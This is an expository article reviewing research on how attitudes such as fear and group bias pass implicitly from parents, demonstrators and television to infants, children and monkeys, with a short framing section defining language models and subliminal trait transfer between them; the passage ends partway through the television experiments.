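# How people pick up attitudes without being taught, and what this tells us about traits passing between language models

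## What an implicit attitude is and how it can pass without teaching

An attitude is a tendency to evaluate a person, group or thing as good or bad. People learn some attitudes from direct instruction. They pick up others from people who never state them, by watching how a parent greets a neighbour or which customers a shopkeeper serves first. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the American psychologist Gordon Allport suggested that even where parents do not teach prejudice, a child may catch it from "an infected atmosphere". He did not explain what infects the atmosphere or how the child catches prejudice from it. Psychologists have since studied how attitudes pass in this way among infants, schoolchildren, trainees and adults. More recently, AI researchers have found something that looks similar in language models, the systems behind chatbots. One model can take on a preference from another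 model's outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to the preference.

Olson and Fazio (2004), in *Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test*, describe an attitude as a link in memory between an object and a person's summary evaluation of it. The link is useful because meeting the object brings the evaluation to mind, which steers the person towards good outcomes and away from bad ones. A person can keep the evaluation after forgetting the reasons for it. For example, someone may recoil from a food without remembering the meal that made them ill. This helps explain how attitudes can pass between people without argument, since an observer needs to acquire only the evaluation, not the reasons for it.

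### Three meanings of "implicit"

Writers on the subject use "implicit" to describe a channel, an influence or a measurement. The channel is implicit when the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the learner watches, conveys the attitude through nonverbal signals such as facial expression, posture, distance, gaze or tone of voice. The influence is implicit when the learner, also called the observer, does not notice that someone else has shaped their attitude. The measurement is implicit when a researcher infers the attitude from behaviour such as reaction times instead of asking about it.

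"Implicit" can describe how someone learned an attitude, their not knowing what influenced it, or how it is measured. Suppose that three cousins, Ida, Tom and Ruth, all come to dislike dogs. Ida sees her uncle flinch and step back whenever a dog comes near. She knows this put her off dogs and says so when asked, so only the way she learned the attitude is implicit. Tom hears his uncle complain about filthy, dangerous dogs at every family dinner. Years later he says openly that he dislikes dogs, but he is sure that he reached this view by himself, so what is implicit is only the influence. Ruth reads a leaflet about dog bites and remembers how it unsettled her. She tells her dog-owning friends that she loves dogs, but in a sorting task on a computer she is slower to put dogs together with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. She learned from words and knows what influenced her, so only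 the measurement is implicit.

People may know about an attitude that an implicit measure detects, and may know where it came from, but researchers have often taken a result on such a measure as a sign that the attitude is unconscious. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, attribute this habit to memory experiments of the 1980s, in which indirect tests picked up traces of events that people could not consciously recall. By the early 1990s methodologists had argued convincingly that an indirect test is not a pure indicator of unconscious processes, and Greenwald and colleagues recommend using "implicit" only to describe how something is measured. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* replaces the word with "indirect", because the only feature such measures share is that they infer an evaluation from performance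 on a task. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* reports that people can predict their own results on a test of gender stereotypes with some accuracy. An experimenter who wants to show unconscious learning therefore has to test awareness separately, for example by asking observers whether they noticed any pattern in what they watched.

### The Implicit Association Test

The best-known implicit measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues published in 1998. It relies on people sorting items faster when the things that share a response key already go together in their memory. *The Implicit Association Test* (Ratliff and Smith, 2024), a review of 25 years of research, explains the procedure with a version about age that includes no questions about old people. Faces and words appear one at a time on a screen, and the respondent presses the E key or the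 I key as quickly as possible. In one task, E is for old faces and positive words, and I is for young faces and negative words. Then the faces swap keys, so that young faces go with positive words and old faces with negative ones.

The standard form has seven blocks of trials. Respondents practise sorting the faces in block 1 and the words in block 2, then do both together in blocks 3 and 4. In block 5 they practise the faces with the keys switched, and in blocks 6 and 7 they do the combined task in its new arrangement. The score, called *D*, is a standardised difference in speed:

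*D* = (mean time when old faces share a key with positive words − mean time when young faces do) ÷ standard deviation of the respondent's times

If someone averages 850 milliseconds in the first arrangement and 700 in the second, and their times have a standard deviation of 300, their *D* score is (850 − 700) ÷ 300, or 0.5. Researchers read this as a preference for the young. A score of zero means the person was equally fast in both arrangements. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people from looking more biased just because they respond slowly and unevenly.

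Visitors to Project Implicit, a public website that hosts the test, have completed more than 40 million IATs. About 67 per cent of those who take the race version score in the direction of preferring White people to Black people. Ratliff and Smith report that the figure is 73 per cent among White participants and 41 per cent among Black participants. These visitors are volunteers and do not represent any population. Even a better sample would not show whether a Black respondent with such a score prefers White people or just knows very well how their society portrays each group.

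Uhlmann, Poehlman and Nosek (2012), in *Automatic Associations*, ask whether such associations reflect personal attitudes or cultural knowledge. Olson and Fazio argue that the IAT mixes the two. A person with a peanut allergy knows that most people like peanuts, and that knowledge can speed up the pairing of "peanut" with "pleasant" even though it plays no part in the person's own evaluation. Olson and Fazio cite an earlier experiment by Karpinski and Hilton in which the IAT showed a stronger preference for apples over candy bars than participants reported. When participants were offered a choice between the two foods at the end, their own reports predicted which they took, but their IAT scores did not. Olson and Fazio then built a personalised version of the test, which replaces the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like". White respondents showed less racial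 prejudice on this version, and its scores agreed better with people's stated attitudes and intentions. These results fit their account, but the new labels may also prompt people to evaluate the items openly, which would itself bring the scores closer to self-reports.

Other evidence suggests that the IAT measures personal attitudes rather than knowledge of the culture. Across seven studies with 107,709 respondents, IAT scores correlated with people's stated attitudes, and those attitudes accounted for any correlation between the scores and cultural knowledge. Some psychologists also doubt that anyone can separate a person's own associations from those of the culture that formed them. The distinction still matters for research on transmission. If observers' IAT scores shift after they watch someone behave coldly towards a group, they may have come to dislike the group, or they may have learned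 only that other people dislike it. Evidence about what the observers then say and do helps show which happened.

On a third reading, closer to Allport's atmosphere, the test measures surroundings more than people. Some researchers infer this because one person's score often changes between sittings, while averages for whole places stay fairly steady. Ratliff and Smith cite the finding that White residents' scores show more anti-Black bias today in American counties that depended more on enslaved labour in 1860. This correlation across counties does not show how a history of slavery affects a respondent born a century later. Greenwald and colleagues maintain that the IAT measures stable properties of individuals, but with a good deal of noise. Averaging over a county would remove that noise, so their view would also explain the steady averages.

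The scores contain a lot of noise. When the same people take the test twice, their two scores correlate at *r* = .50 on average across 58 studies, where 1 would mean the two sittings rank everyone identically. Greenwald and colleagues consider this adequate for comparing the average scores of groups, such as observers who watched friendly behaviour and observers who watched cold behaviour, but not for judging one person from one test. Averaging eight tests spread over two years raised the figure to .89. Young children, who tire quickly, usually get fewer trials, which can lower reliability further. Scores also drift towards zero when people repeat the test, so an experiment that measures change needs a comparison group.

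Critics add that the scores predict behaviour poorly. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) reports a study of 2,114 White Americans, carried out jointly by researchers with opposing views (an adversarial collaboration). Self-reports explained about 45 per cent of the variation in discriminatory behaviour in laboratory tasks, and implicit measures explained about a further 2.5 per cent. Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, conclude that asking people is usually the better option. A critical blog post, Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), points out that different implicit measures also tend to agree poorly with one another. Ratliff and Smith defend the IAT as valid but accept that it may be noisier than self-report. An experiment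 therefore provides much stronger evidence if it finds the same change in an implicit measure, in what people say and in how they act than if it finds the change in the IAT alone.

### Three ways to learn an attitude from someone else

Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much someone likes something because it has repeatedly appeared with something else pleasant or unpleasant. A boy who sees his mother scowl every time a certain neighbour comes to the door may come to dislike the neighbour, even if he has no belief about why she scowls.

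Inference from another's behaviour does involve such a belief, or at least an expectation. The boy takes the scowl as evidence that the neighbour is unpleasant or dangerous. Weisbuch and Pauker (2011), in *The Nonverbal Transmission of Intergroup Bias*, call this informational influence and expect it to be weak in people who are already certain. For example, an adult who saw someone recoil from a chair would not become afraid of chairs. The inference can also go wrong without the observer noticing. *Transmission of social bias through observational learning* describes experiments in which people watched a biased demonstrator choose between members of two groups. The observers formed a preference of their own and attributed it mainly to how the groups behaved, although the groups behaved alike.

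In imitation, the boy copies his mother's scowl or keeps his distance as she does, and the copied expression or habit may bring a feeling with it. People also adopt others' reactions in order to belong, which Weisbuch and Pauker call normative influence. Unlike informational influence, it can sway someone who already knows the group well.

Weisbuch and Pauker doubt that conditioning or mimicry can explain how bias spreads. They argue that if a scowl made everything near it unpleasant, observers would come to dislike the person scowling, who in most experiments belongs to their own group, but observers turn against the target instead. This objection to conditioning isn't decisive, because observers who follow the scowling person's gaze may associate the scowl mainly with the target. Weisbuch and Pauker also argue that mimicry doesn't explain why observers would copy the scowling person rather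 than the target, or why the feeling would extend to the target's whole group. They propose that observers first learn which groups tend to draw cold reactions, without trying to and without being able to put it into words, and that informational or normative influence then turns this expectation into an attitude of their own. They rely partly on experiments with silent television clips, in which viewers' attitudes shifted although a separate group of viewers could not identify the pattern.

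One scowl can set off all of these processes at once, so an experiment can show that an attitude passed without showing how it passed. Better experiments test cases where the accounts predict different results. For instance, if observers are drawing inferences, the effect should shrink once they learn that the demonstrator had no reason for the reaction, but a conditioned dislike could well persist.

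Researchers who study cultural evolution also classify transmission by who learns from whom, using terms borrowed from the study of disease. Vertical transmission is from parents to children, oblique transmission is from other adults of the parents' generation, such as teachers, and horizontal transmission is between peers. A girl could learn the same dislike by the same process through any of these routes, but the route affects how far the dislike spreads, because a parent influences a few children while a teacher may influence hundreds.

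### Language models

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine these probabilities. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model assigns a higher probability to the words that actually come next in the training text. A base model is a trained model, with its particular weights, used as the starting point for further training. Fine-tuning trains a base model further on a smaller set of examples. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A trait is a measurable tendency in a model's outputs, such as naming owls as its favourite animal. A student trained on a teacher's praise of owls can be expected to praise owls too. Researchers use the term subliminal learning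 when the student acquires the trait from data with no meaningful connection to it.

### Five questions for every case

Experiments on toddlers, trainees and language models use such different methods that their results are hard to set side by side directly. The same five questions apply to all of them:

1. What carried the attitude? It may have been a facial expression, a choice between two people, a remark or a string of text.
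2. Could the learner notice it? A person may see the signal clearly and still miss its effect on them.
3. What did the learner have to share with the source? People may need a common group, household or language, and models may need a common base model.
4. How selective was the learner? Observers can discount a demonstrator whom they distrust, or one who seems to know no more than they do.
5. How far did the attitude generalise? A child who learns to avoid one dog may or may not go on to avoid all dogs.

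## Fear learned from another's reactions

Fear is the easiest attitude to study without words, because animals learn it from one another and cannot talk. PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed evolved traits, summarises a 1980 study in which the psychologist Susan Mineka and two colleagues compared ten wild-reared rhesus monkeys with ten reared in laboratories. Most of the wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear of both real and toy snakes and were unwilling to approach food on the far side of one, while most of the laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only mildly. Experience evidently matters, but a monkey that had to be bitten to learn the fear might die. In the mid-1980s, Mineka's group found that most laboratory-reared monkeys quickly developed an intense fear of snakes after a few sessions of watching a wild-reared monkey panic at one.

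### Snakes and flowers on videotape

In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) asked whether a monkey would learn to fear anything it saw another monkey fear. For a fair test, the demonstrator had to be as frightened of flowers as of snakes, because their earlier experiments had shown that observers acquire more fear from a more frightened demonstrator. If the demonstrator panicked at a snake and only glanced at a flower, observers would learn more fear of the snake, regardless of any predisposition of their own.

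They avoided the problem by editing videotape. They filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one, then replaced the snake in the picture with a smaller toy snake or with silk flowers of similar length. Both versions showed the same monkey behaving in the same way, with only the object in front of it changed.

The observers in Experiment 1 were 22 laboratory-reared monkeys with no experience of snakes or flowers. Each monkey was tested in a cage facing an open plastic box, and had to reach over whatever was in the box to get a treat from the far ledge. The researchers timed the reach, up to 60 seconds, and counted 12 signs of disturbance, such as grimacing, clutching the cage and backing away. Before training, one group reached over toy snakes about as quickly as over wooden blocks, and the other group did the same with flowers.

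Each monkey then watched two tapes in each of 12 sessions over three or four weeks. A tape contained six one-minute scenes of fear and 14 short scenes in which the demonstrator calmly reached over a wooden block. Each observer could watch nearly two and a half hours of another monkey's fear. Afterwards, the monkeys in the snake group hesitated longer before reaching over toy snakes than over blocks, and the snakes disturbed them more. Those in the flower group reached over flowers as readily as before.

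Monkeys could learn about flowers on a screen, even though they did not learn to fear them. Cook and Mineka had already tested whether the flowers made too little impression, in a separate experiment where the same videotaped images signalled a reward. Monkeys learned at about the same rate whether the signal was a flower or a toy snake.

Snakes also differ from flowers in being animals, so Experiment 2 compared a toy crocodile with a toy rabbit. Each of its 20 observers saw both toys. For one group, the demonstrator seemed terrified of the crocodile and calm beside the rabbit. For the other, it seemed terrified of the rabbit and calm beside the crocodile. The first group came to avoid the crocodile. The second group feared neither toy and was less disturbed by the rabbit at the end than at the start. This also counts against the idea that watching a frightened monkey makes observers wary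 of reptiles, whatever the monkey fears. In that case, the second group would have become wary of the crocodile too, since it had seen the same toy and the same frightened behaviour.

Some results of Experiment 1 fell just short of statistical significance in a second test apparatus. In Experiment 2, the crocodile group's rise in disturbance narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold (*p* = .0126 against .0125), although its rise in avoidance was clear. Another limitation is that all the fearful footage showed monkeys looking at snakes. If monkeys react to snakes in a distinctive way, the filmed reaction would have suited a snake or a crocodile better than a flower, and observers may have noticed the mismatch.

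Despite these doubts, the experiments show that an animal can adopt another's evaluation from its expression and behaviour alone, and that the learner's predispositions affect which evaluations it adopts. Some traits also pass between language models more readily than others.

One of the two demonstrators had grown up in a laboratory and had learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey in an earlier experiment, so some of the fear the observers saw was second-hand. Every observer watched both demonstrators, so the study cannot show whether the second-hand fear alone would have been enough to make them afraid.

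### How the fear attaches to the snake

A later paper by Mineka and Cook looked more closely at how this fear is learned. All the observers were distressed when they first watched a frightened demonstrator. In later sessions, those who could not see the snake got used to the display and calmed down, while those who could see it went on showing fear. In a further experiment, a single session produced a significant fear of snakes. Mineka and Cook interpret this as conditioning, in which the demonstrator's alarm is unpleasant to watch at first and the observer comes to fear the snake that appears with it. The result does not rule out inference, however, because an observer that took the alarm as evidence of danger might behave in much the same way.

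Conditioning alone does not explain why fear of snakes and crocodiles is learned more easily than fear of flowers and rabbits. In 1971, the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that natural selection favoured ancestors who quickly learned to fear certain dangers, an idea known as preparedness theory. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, developed this theory by proposing an evolved "fear module", a brain system centred on the amygdala that responds most readily to ancient threats, works automatically and is hard to override by reasoning.

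The monkey experiments support such a theory better than most human experiments could, because nearly every human adult has heard something bad about snakes. The experiments don't show how a monkey recognises a danger it has never met. People tend to fear animals that look slimy or move suddenly, but the monkeys were watching rubber toys on a screen. Cook and Mineka also concede that there is little direct evidence that crocodiles ever preyed on rhesus monkeys. They suggest testing primates that evolved in places without dangerous snakes. If the bias is an adaptation to such snakes, those primates should lack it.

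### Protection by a calm demonstrator

Earlier experience can also block this learning. In 1986 Mineka and Cook reported an experiment in which monkeys first watched a demonstrator behave calmly around snakes and only later watched a frightened one. Watching the calm demonstrator first protected the monkeys against acquiring the fear, an effect Mineka and Cook called immunisation.

The same thing seems to happen in young children. *Stimulus fear-relevance and the vicarious learning pathway to childhood fears* (Askew, Dunne and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2007 experiment by Egliston and Rapee in which toddlers did not learn to fear an object from someone else's reaction if they had already seen their mother respond positively to it. What an observer learns from a frightened reaction therefore depends partly on the reactions they saw earlier. This matters in families, where a child may see one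 parent shrink from a dog and the other stroke it, whereas most laboratory experiments show the child only one reaction to each object.

### Infants who check a parent's face

Between about 10 and 14 months, infants begin to look at a parent when they meet something unfamiliar and to adjust their response to the parent's reaction. Psychologists call this social referencing. *Maternal Emotional Signaling* (Sorce et al., 1985) studied it with the visual cliff, a table with an apparent drop under a sheet of safety glass. In one of the paper's studies, 36 one-year-olds faced a drop that looked about 30 centimetres deep. Pilot work had shown that infants stopped at the edge of such a drop and looked to their mothers, who stood on the far side. In the study, 74 per cent of the infants crossed when the mother posed a happy face, and none crossed when she posed a fearful one.

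To cross, an infant had to crawl towards a frightened-looking mother, so some may have been avoiding her rather than the drop. A version with a drop of only a few centimetres makes this explanation less likely. I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a teaching page from the University of Washington, reports that nearly 75 per cent of infants did not look to the caregiver before crossing the shallow cliff. Those who looked and saw a fearful face crossed anyway. Infants evidently rely on the expression when they are unsure, as Weisbuch and Pauker's account of informational influence would predict.

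The cliff experiment shows how an expression guides an infant at the moment of decision, but not whether the infant keeps the evaluation once the expression has gone. Gerull and Rapee (2002), in *Mother knows best*, tested this with 30 toddlers aged 15 to 20 months, using a rubber snake and a rubber spider. Each mother reacted negatively to one toy and positively to the other. The toddlers saw the toys again after one minute and after ten, while the mother kept her face neutral. They showed more fear and avoidance of the toy that had drawn the negative reaction, and the difference was still there at ten minutes. Ten minutes is a short delay, but the mother's face no longer carried any information about the toy, so the toddlers were acting on what they remembered.

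### Do children filter fears as monkeys do?

Gerull and Rapee tested only snakes and spiders, which preparedness theory picks out, so they could not tell whether toddlers would learn to fear a flower just as easily. Dubi, Rapee and colleagues (2007), in *Maternal Modeling and the Acquisition of Fear and Avoidance in Toddlers*, repeated the procedure with 71 toddlers and added a rubber mushroom and a rubber flower. They varied which toy each mother reacted to with fear and disgust and which with pleasure. Toddlers again avoided the toy that had drawn the negative reaction. Unlike the monkeys, they did so about equally whether the toy was a snake, spider, mushroom or flower.

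The mothers also spoke, however. Dubi and colleagues told them to avoid emotional words and commands such as "Don't touch", but encouraged them to describe how nice or ugly the toy was. The experiment therefore shows that toddlers learn from a mother's whole reaction, including some of her words. It also stopped at ten minutes, so it could easily have missed a difference in how long the fears lasted. Preparedness theory predicts that people will keep a fear of snakes longer than a fear of flowers, and the evidence from adults is more consistent on this point than on the speed of learning.

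Askew and colleagues ran three experiments on 205 older children, aged six to eleven. Each child saw one unfamiliar animal or plant on a screen ten times with a frightened face beside it, and a different one ten times without a face. The experimenters explained that each face showed how that person had reacted to meeting the animal or plant. In the first experiment, fear of the item shown with frightened faces rose from 1.48 to 2.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, while fear of the other rose only from 1.42 to 1.69. The children also placed a toy figure of themselves on a board that represented a nature reserve, about 42 centimetres from the item shown with frightened faces and about 21 centimetres from the other.

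These effects were as large for flowers as for Australian marsupials. A second experiment found no difference between marsupials and caterpillars, which resemble some commonly feared animals. In the third, the children's reported fear rose clearly for marsupials but only marginally for snakes, which they had feared more to begin with. It did not rise for worms, although worms look like snakes. Some other measures showed no difference among marsupials, snakes and worms, and nothing in the results suggests that the children learned to fear snakes more easily.

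Askew and colleagues suggest that children may bypass any evolved bias when they learn about threats from adults. They also discuss an older alternative by the psychologist Graham Davey, who attributes selective learning to people's existing beliefs about an object. He argues that adults readily connect snakes with harm because they already expect snakes to be harmful. This could explain why adults learn selectively and why children don't when the animals are new to them, but it cannot easily explain why monkeys learned selectively when they had never encountered a snake, a flower, a crocodile or a rabbit.

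Neither theory easily explains all the results, but differences between the experiments could account for the conflict. The monkeys had only another animal's behaviour to learn from, whereas the toddlers also heard their mothers comment and the older children were told what the faces meant. Human children also have good reason to trust adults about dangers that people did not evolve to fear, such as electrical sockets. The dispute remains unresolved, and people may be less selective than the monkeys in which fears they learn from others.

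An earlier experiment by Askew and Field, published in 2007, helps test whether children in such studies merely say what the experimenter wants to hear. It used the same procedure with children aged seven to nine. The children reported more fear of the animals they had seen with frightened faces, and they were slower to approach a box that they believed held one. Affective priming, an implicit measure that infers an attitude from how seeing a picture affects responses to pleasant and unpleasant items that follow, also detected the change three months later. A wish to please the experimenter is unlikely to explain all three results. The change also did not appear to depend on the children being explicitly aware of which animal had been paired with which faces.

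### How large the effect is in infants

*Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life* (Nimphy, Venetikidi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 studies of children up to 30 months old and pooled most of them in a meta-analysis. After a parent reacted fearfully, infants showed more fear (Hedges' *g* = 0.39, from 17 samples) and more avoidance (*g* = 0.46, from 19 samples). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.39 means that about 65 per cent of infants whose parent reacted fearfully show more fear than the average infant in the comparison group. Researchers usually call this a small to medium effect.

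In 21 of the 23 studies, the comparison group consisted only of infants whose parents behaved positively, for example by smiling. The effect therefore mostly measures how differently infants respond to a frightened parent and a cheerful one, and some of it may come from cheerful parents making infants bolder.

When the reviewers considered the studies one at a time, only six of 17 found a significant effect on fear, and 11 of 21 found one on avoidance. Small samples could explain many of the null results, since an experiment with 30 infants in each of two groups would detect a true effect of 0.4 only about a third of the time. But the results also varied far more than chance alone would produce. Some studies found an effect only for fathers, only for girls or only at certain ages, and these scattered findings may be partly due to chance.

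The review provides less evidence about nonverbal signals than its title suggests, because 18 of the 23 studies combined them with words. For example, a parent might look alarmed and say "this is scary, right?" Among the studies that used expression alone, one using the visual cliff found a strong effect, but two others, with only 11 and 18 infants, found no reliable effect on whether infants approached a toy. The pooled figure doesn't separate the effect of facial expressions from the effect of voice and words.

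Nimphy and colleagues also looked at whether infants are more easily influenced if they are high in behavioural inhibition, a tendency to react to anything new with caution and withdrawal. Across all the studies, a parent's fear increased avoidance more in inhibited infants. The difference was no longer significant when the analysis included only experiments in which researchers told parents how to react. In the other studies, parents and infants behaved as they normally would, so shared genes or months of earlier experience could have produced some of the link. An infant's temperament may well affect how much fear it learns from a parent, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the monkeys' bias towards snakes.

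### When parents put the threat into words

Nimphy, Mitrou and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Parental Verbal Threat Information in Children's Fear Acquisition*, found a much larger effect when parents describe a danger. Across 17 samples of children and adolescents, threatening information from a parent was associated with more fear (*g* = 1.01). The effect was larger in experiments alone (*g* = 1.26).

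Words may well be more powerful than expressions, but the two meta-analyses are not directly comparable. The children in the later one were older, and five of its 18 reviewed studies combined words with nonverbal signals. Most of its studies measured fear by asking the children about it, whereas the infant studies recorded crying, retreating and reaching. A child who has just heard that an animal bites can say it is frightening without feeling much fear. In one of the experiments, children whose parents had described a stranger as threatening reported more fear, but their heart rate and observed behaviour did not reliably change. In another, with real animals, the children's stated beliefs changed little, but they took longer to put a hand into the animal's box.

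Dubi and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Field and colleagues that compared the two routes. Children aged seven to nine learned about toy monsters either from a story or from a video of a woman who acted afraid of one. Only the story significantly increased the fear they reported. The woman in the video was not their mother, and nobody measured whether the children would keep their distance from the monster.

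## Group preferences learned from body language

Facial expressions and tone of voice can also convey an attitude towards people, and a child who sees adults treat members of two groups differently may start to prefer one group. Psychologists have studied this in preschoolers, using videos in which adults clearly favoured one person, and most of the children could say whom the adults liked better. They have also studied it in television viewers, using dozens of short, silent clips in which characters treated people of one race better than people of another. The viewers seemed unable to say which race was treated better.

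### The same words in a warm or a cold voice

Skinner, Meltzoff and Olson (2017), in *"Catching" Social Bias*, showed four- and five-year-olds a 30-second video of an actor with a woman on either side of her, one in a black shirt and one in a dark red shirt. The actor said "hi" to each woman. A second actor then took her place, greeted both women and gave each an identical toy egg. Both actors smiled at one woman, leaned towards her and spoke warmly, but scowled at the other, leaned away and spoke coldly. The actors said the same words to both women, who responded in the same mild, almost neutral way, so nothing the women did could explain the preference. The researchers varied from child to child which woman the actors favoured, which side she was on and whom the actors greeted first.

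Each child watched the video twice, then pointed to the woman they liked better and to the one who should get a stuffed toy. Another video showed the same warm and cold treatment, and each woman gave a wooden block a made-up name, either "snegg" or "hoon". The children said which name was right. In Experiment 1, the children then saw each woman do something odd with a purple cone, such as putting it on her head, and showed the experimenter what to do with it. In Experiment 2, a friend of each woman did this instead, and the children also said which friend they liked better.

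| Children's choice | Experiment 1 (67 children) | Experiment 2 (81 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the favoured woman better | 67% | 75% |
| Gave her the toy | 66% | 69% |
| Used her name for the block | 63% | 62% |
| Copied her action with the cone | 57% | not tested |
| Liked her friend better | not tested | 56% |
| Copied her friend's action | not tested | 62% |

If the children whom the video did not affect chose at random, half of them would have picked the favoured woman, which would mean the video swayed about a third of the children in Experiment 1 and half of those in Experiment 2. The results for copying her action and for liking her friend did not differ significantly from chance, and those for the block's name were borderline (*p* = .050 and .045). Children who pointed to the favoured woman may have been giving the answer they thought the experimenter wanted. Copying is a less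 obvious test of liking, but its results were weaker.

Skinner and colleagues excluded children who could not say whom the actors had liked better, which removed 10 of the 81 children recruited for Experiment 1 and 17 of the 107 for Experiment 2. They reasoned that a child who missed such an obvious preference had probably not been paying attention. However, they asked this question last, after the children had made their own choices. A child who preferred the other woman might have assumed that the actors did too, and excluding that child would have removed a choice that went against the prediction. When the researchers put the excluded children back, the effects became slightly weaker but kept the same direction. Even if all ten excluded children in Experiment 1 had preferred the other woman, the figure for liking would still have been 58 per cent, down from 67, but that result would not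 have been statistically significant.

The researchers also recruited three-year-olds, but stopped because these children struggled with the tasks and with noticing whom the adults preferred. Much younger children can use their mother's facial expression to judge a toy, as the experiments on fear showed, but comparing how strangers on a screen treat two people is probably harder.

The main results therefore come from children who saw the adults' preference and could report it. The adults conveyed their attitude implicitly, through nonverbal signals, but the researchers asked the children directly about their preferences. *Young Children & Implicit Racial Biases* (Meltzoff and Gilliam, 2024) presents these experiments as evidence of how children acquire implicit racial biases. But the experiments don't show that children can acquire a bias without noticing it, and the groups in them had nothing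 to do with race. Skinner and colleagues acknowledge that their signals were obvious and that subtler ones might not have the same effect. They also couldn't tell whether the warmth or the coldness mattered more, since every child saw both.

### From one person to a whole group

Experiment 2 tested whether children's preference for one woman over another extended to her group. The experimenter told the children that one woman was in "the dark-red group" and the other in "the black group", then introduced each woman's best friend from the same group. With liking and copying combined, children chose the favoured woman's friend an average of 1.17 times out of two, where chance would give one. This effect (*d* = 0.25, on nearly the same scale as Hedges' *g*) was less than half as large as the effect for the women themselves (*d* = 0.59). The children may also have been thinking of friendship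 rather than groups, since someone who dislikes a person may well expect to dislike her best friend.

The same researchers tested groups more directly in two further preregistered experiments. *Acquiring group bias* (Skinner, Olson and Meltzoff, 2020) reports that preschoolers favoured a group, whether small or large, if they had seen one of its members receive the warmer treatment. In an interview for Springer Nature, also titled *Acquiring Group Bias*, Allison Skinner explains that one person in the video was from a place called "Blackpine" and the other from "Redvale". The children preferred the place whose representative the actor had treated warmly. They also tended to accept the name its members gave an unfamiliar object and were more interested in interacting with them.

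Meltzoff and Gilliam describe a version in which the new people shared only a shirt colour with one of the women in the video. When the children had to add someone to a game, they tended to pass over people wearing the same colour as the woman the actors had treated coldly. In real life, a child who did this would have fewer chances to discover that the dislike was unfounded. Skinner adds that other people might see the child avoiding the group and learn from that too. The experiments did not test either possibility.

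The children judged a whole place by how an actor treated one person from it, but they had no other information about it. Most children who see a parent behave coldly towards a member of a real group will also have seen other people treat its members differently. In the research on fear, a calm demonstrator protected monkeys against learning from a frightened one, and earlier friendly encounters might protect children in a similar way. In his workshop slides, *Acquiring Social Bias in Early Childhood*, Meltzoff (2021) lists several open questions, including how long these group biases last, whether children would learn them as readily from other children, and whether a parent would have more influence than a stranger.

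### When the words are friendly

Luigi Castelli, Cristina De Dea and Drew Nesdale had already studied attitudes towards a real group in a 2008 experiment with White Italian children aged three to six. The children watched a video of a White adult interacting with a Black adult. Those who saw cold nonverbal signals later expressed more negative attitudes towards Black people than those who saw warm ones. Lamer, Dvorak and colleagues used the experiment to plan their own, and put its effect at *d* = 0.66 in *The Transmission of Gender Stereotypes Through Televised Patterns of Nonverbal Bias* (2022). White Italian children of that age typically prefer White people already, so the video may have strengthened or brought out an existing attitude. The experiments with shirt colours and fictitious places provide better evidence that body language can create a new one.

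Castelli and his colleagues also varied what the White adult said. Scientific American's *How Kids Catch Our Social Biases* reports that when the adult made friendly or neutral remarks while behaving coldly, the children seemed to ignore the words. Parents who take care to speak politely to or about people they dislike may therefore undo the effect through their manner.

The result seems to conflict with the research on fear, in which parents' spoken warnings had larger effects than their expressions. But the parents in those experiments described a danger to the child, whereas the adult in the Italian video was talking to the person he disliked. A polite remark is weak evidence of what someone thinks, since people often have to be polite. Children might take more notice if an adult told them directly that someone was kind. In her interview, Skinner similarly suggests that positive information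 about people who are treated coldly could help counteract the influence of that treatment.

### Race bias in television drama

In everyday life, people rarely treat others so differently that they scowl at one and smile at another. Weisbuch, Pauker and Ambady (2009), in *The Subtle Transmission of Race Bias via Televised Nonverbal Behavior*, looked for a bias that would emerge only across many scenes. They chose 11 popular American shows, with an average weekly audience of nine million each, that had recurring White and Black characters of roughly equal status. For each of 30 characters, they took nine ten-second clips of the character interacting with a White person. They removed the sound and cropped out the featured character, leaving only the others visible. 23 White students who had not seen any of the shows rated how well those others treated the unseen person, on a scale from −3 to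 +3.

White characters averaged 0.16 and Black characters −0.04 (*p* = .047). Black characters received slightly better treatment on two of the 11 shows. Other students' ratings of the characters' attractiveness, sociability, kindness and intelligence showed no significant differences that might explain the gap.

Another group of students read transcripts of the clips and rated how favourably the other characters spoke to each character. White characters again scored higher, at 0.17 against 0.04, but the difference was not significant. Weisbuch and colleagues took this as a sign that the bias was in body language rather than in words. However, with only 30 characters, they could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.20 in body language from one of 0.13 in dialogue, so the scripts may have been biased too.

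In Study 2, the researchers asked 53 White students which of the 11 shows they watched and gave them the race version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), the reaction-time measure of associations. Students whose favourite shows had more nonverbal bias towards White characters tended to show more pro-White bias on the test (*r* = 0.28, *p* = .047). This correlation accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in scores. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly range from almost zero to about 0.5. The correlation with verbal bias was weaker (*r* = 0.15) and not significant, but the sample is too small to show that the two correlations differ. The researchers point out that viewers who already favoured White people may have chosen shows that suited them.

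### Experiments with silent clips

To test cause and effect, Weisbuch and colleagues made two sets of silent clips. In the pro-White set, other characters behaved warmly towards White characters and coldly towards Black ones. The pro-Black set had the opposite pattern. White participants watched one set and then took the IAT, believing it was part of a separate study.

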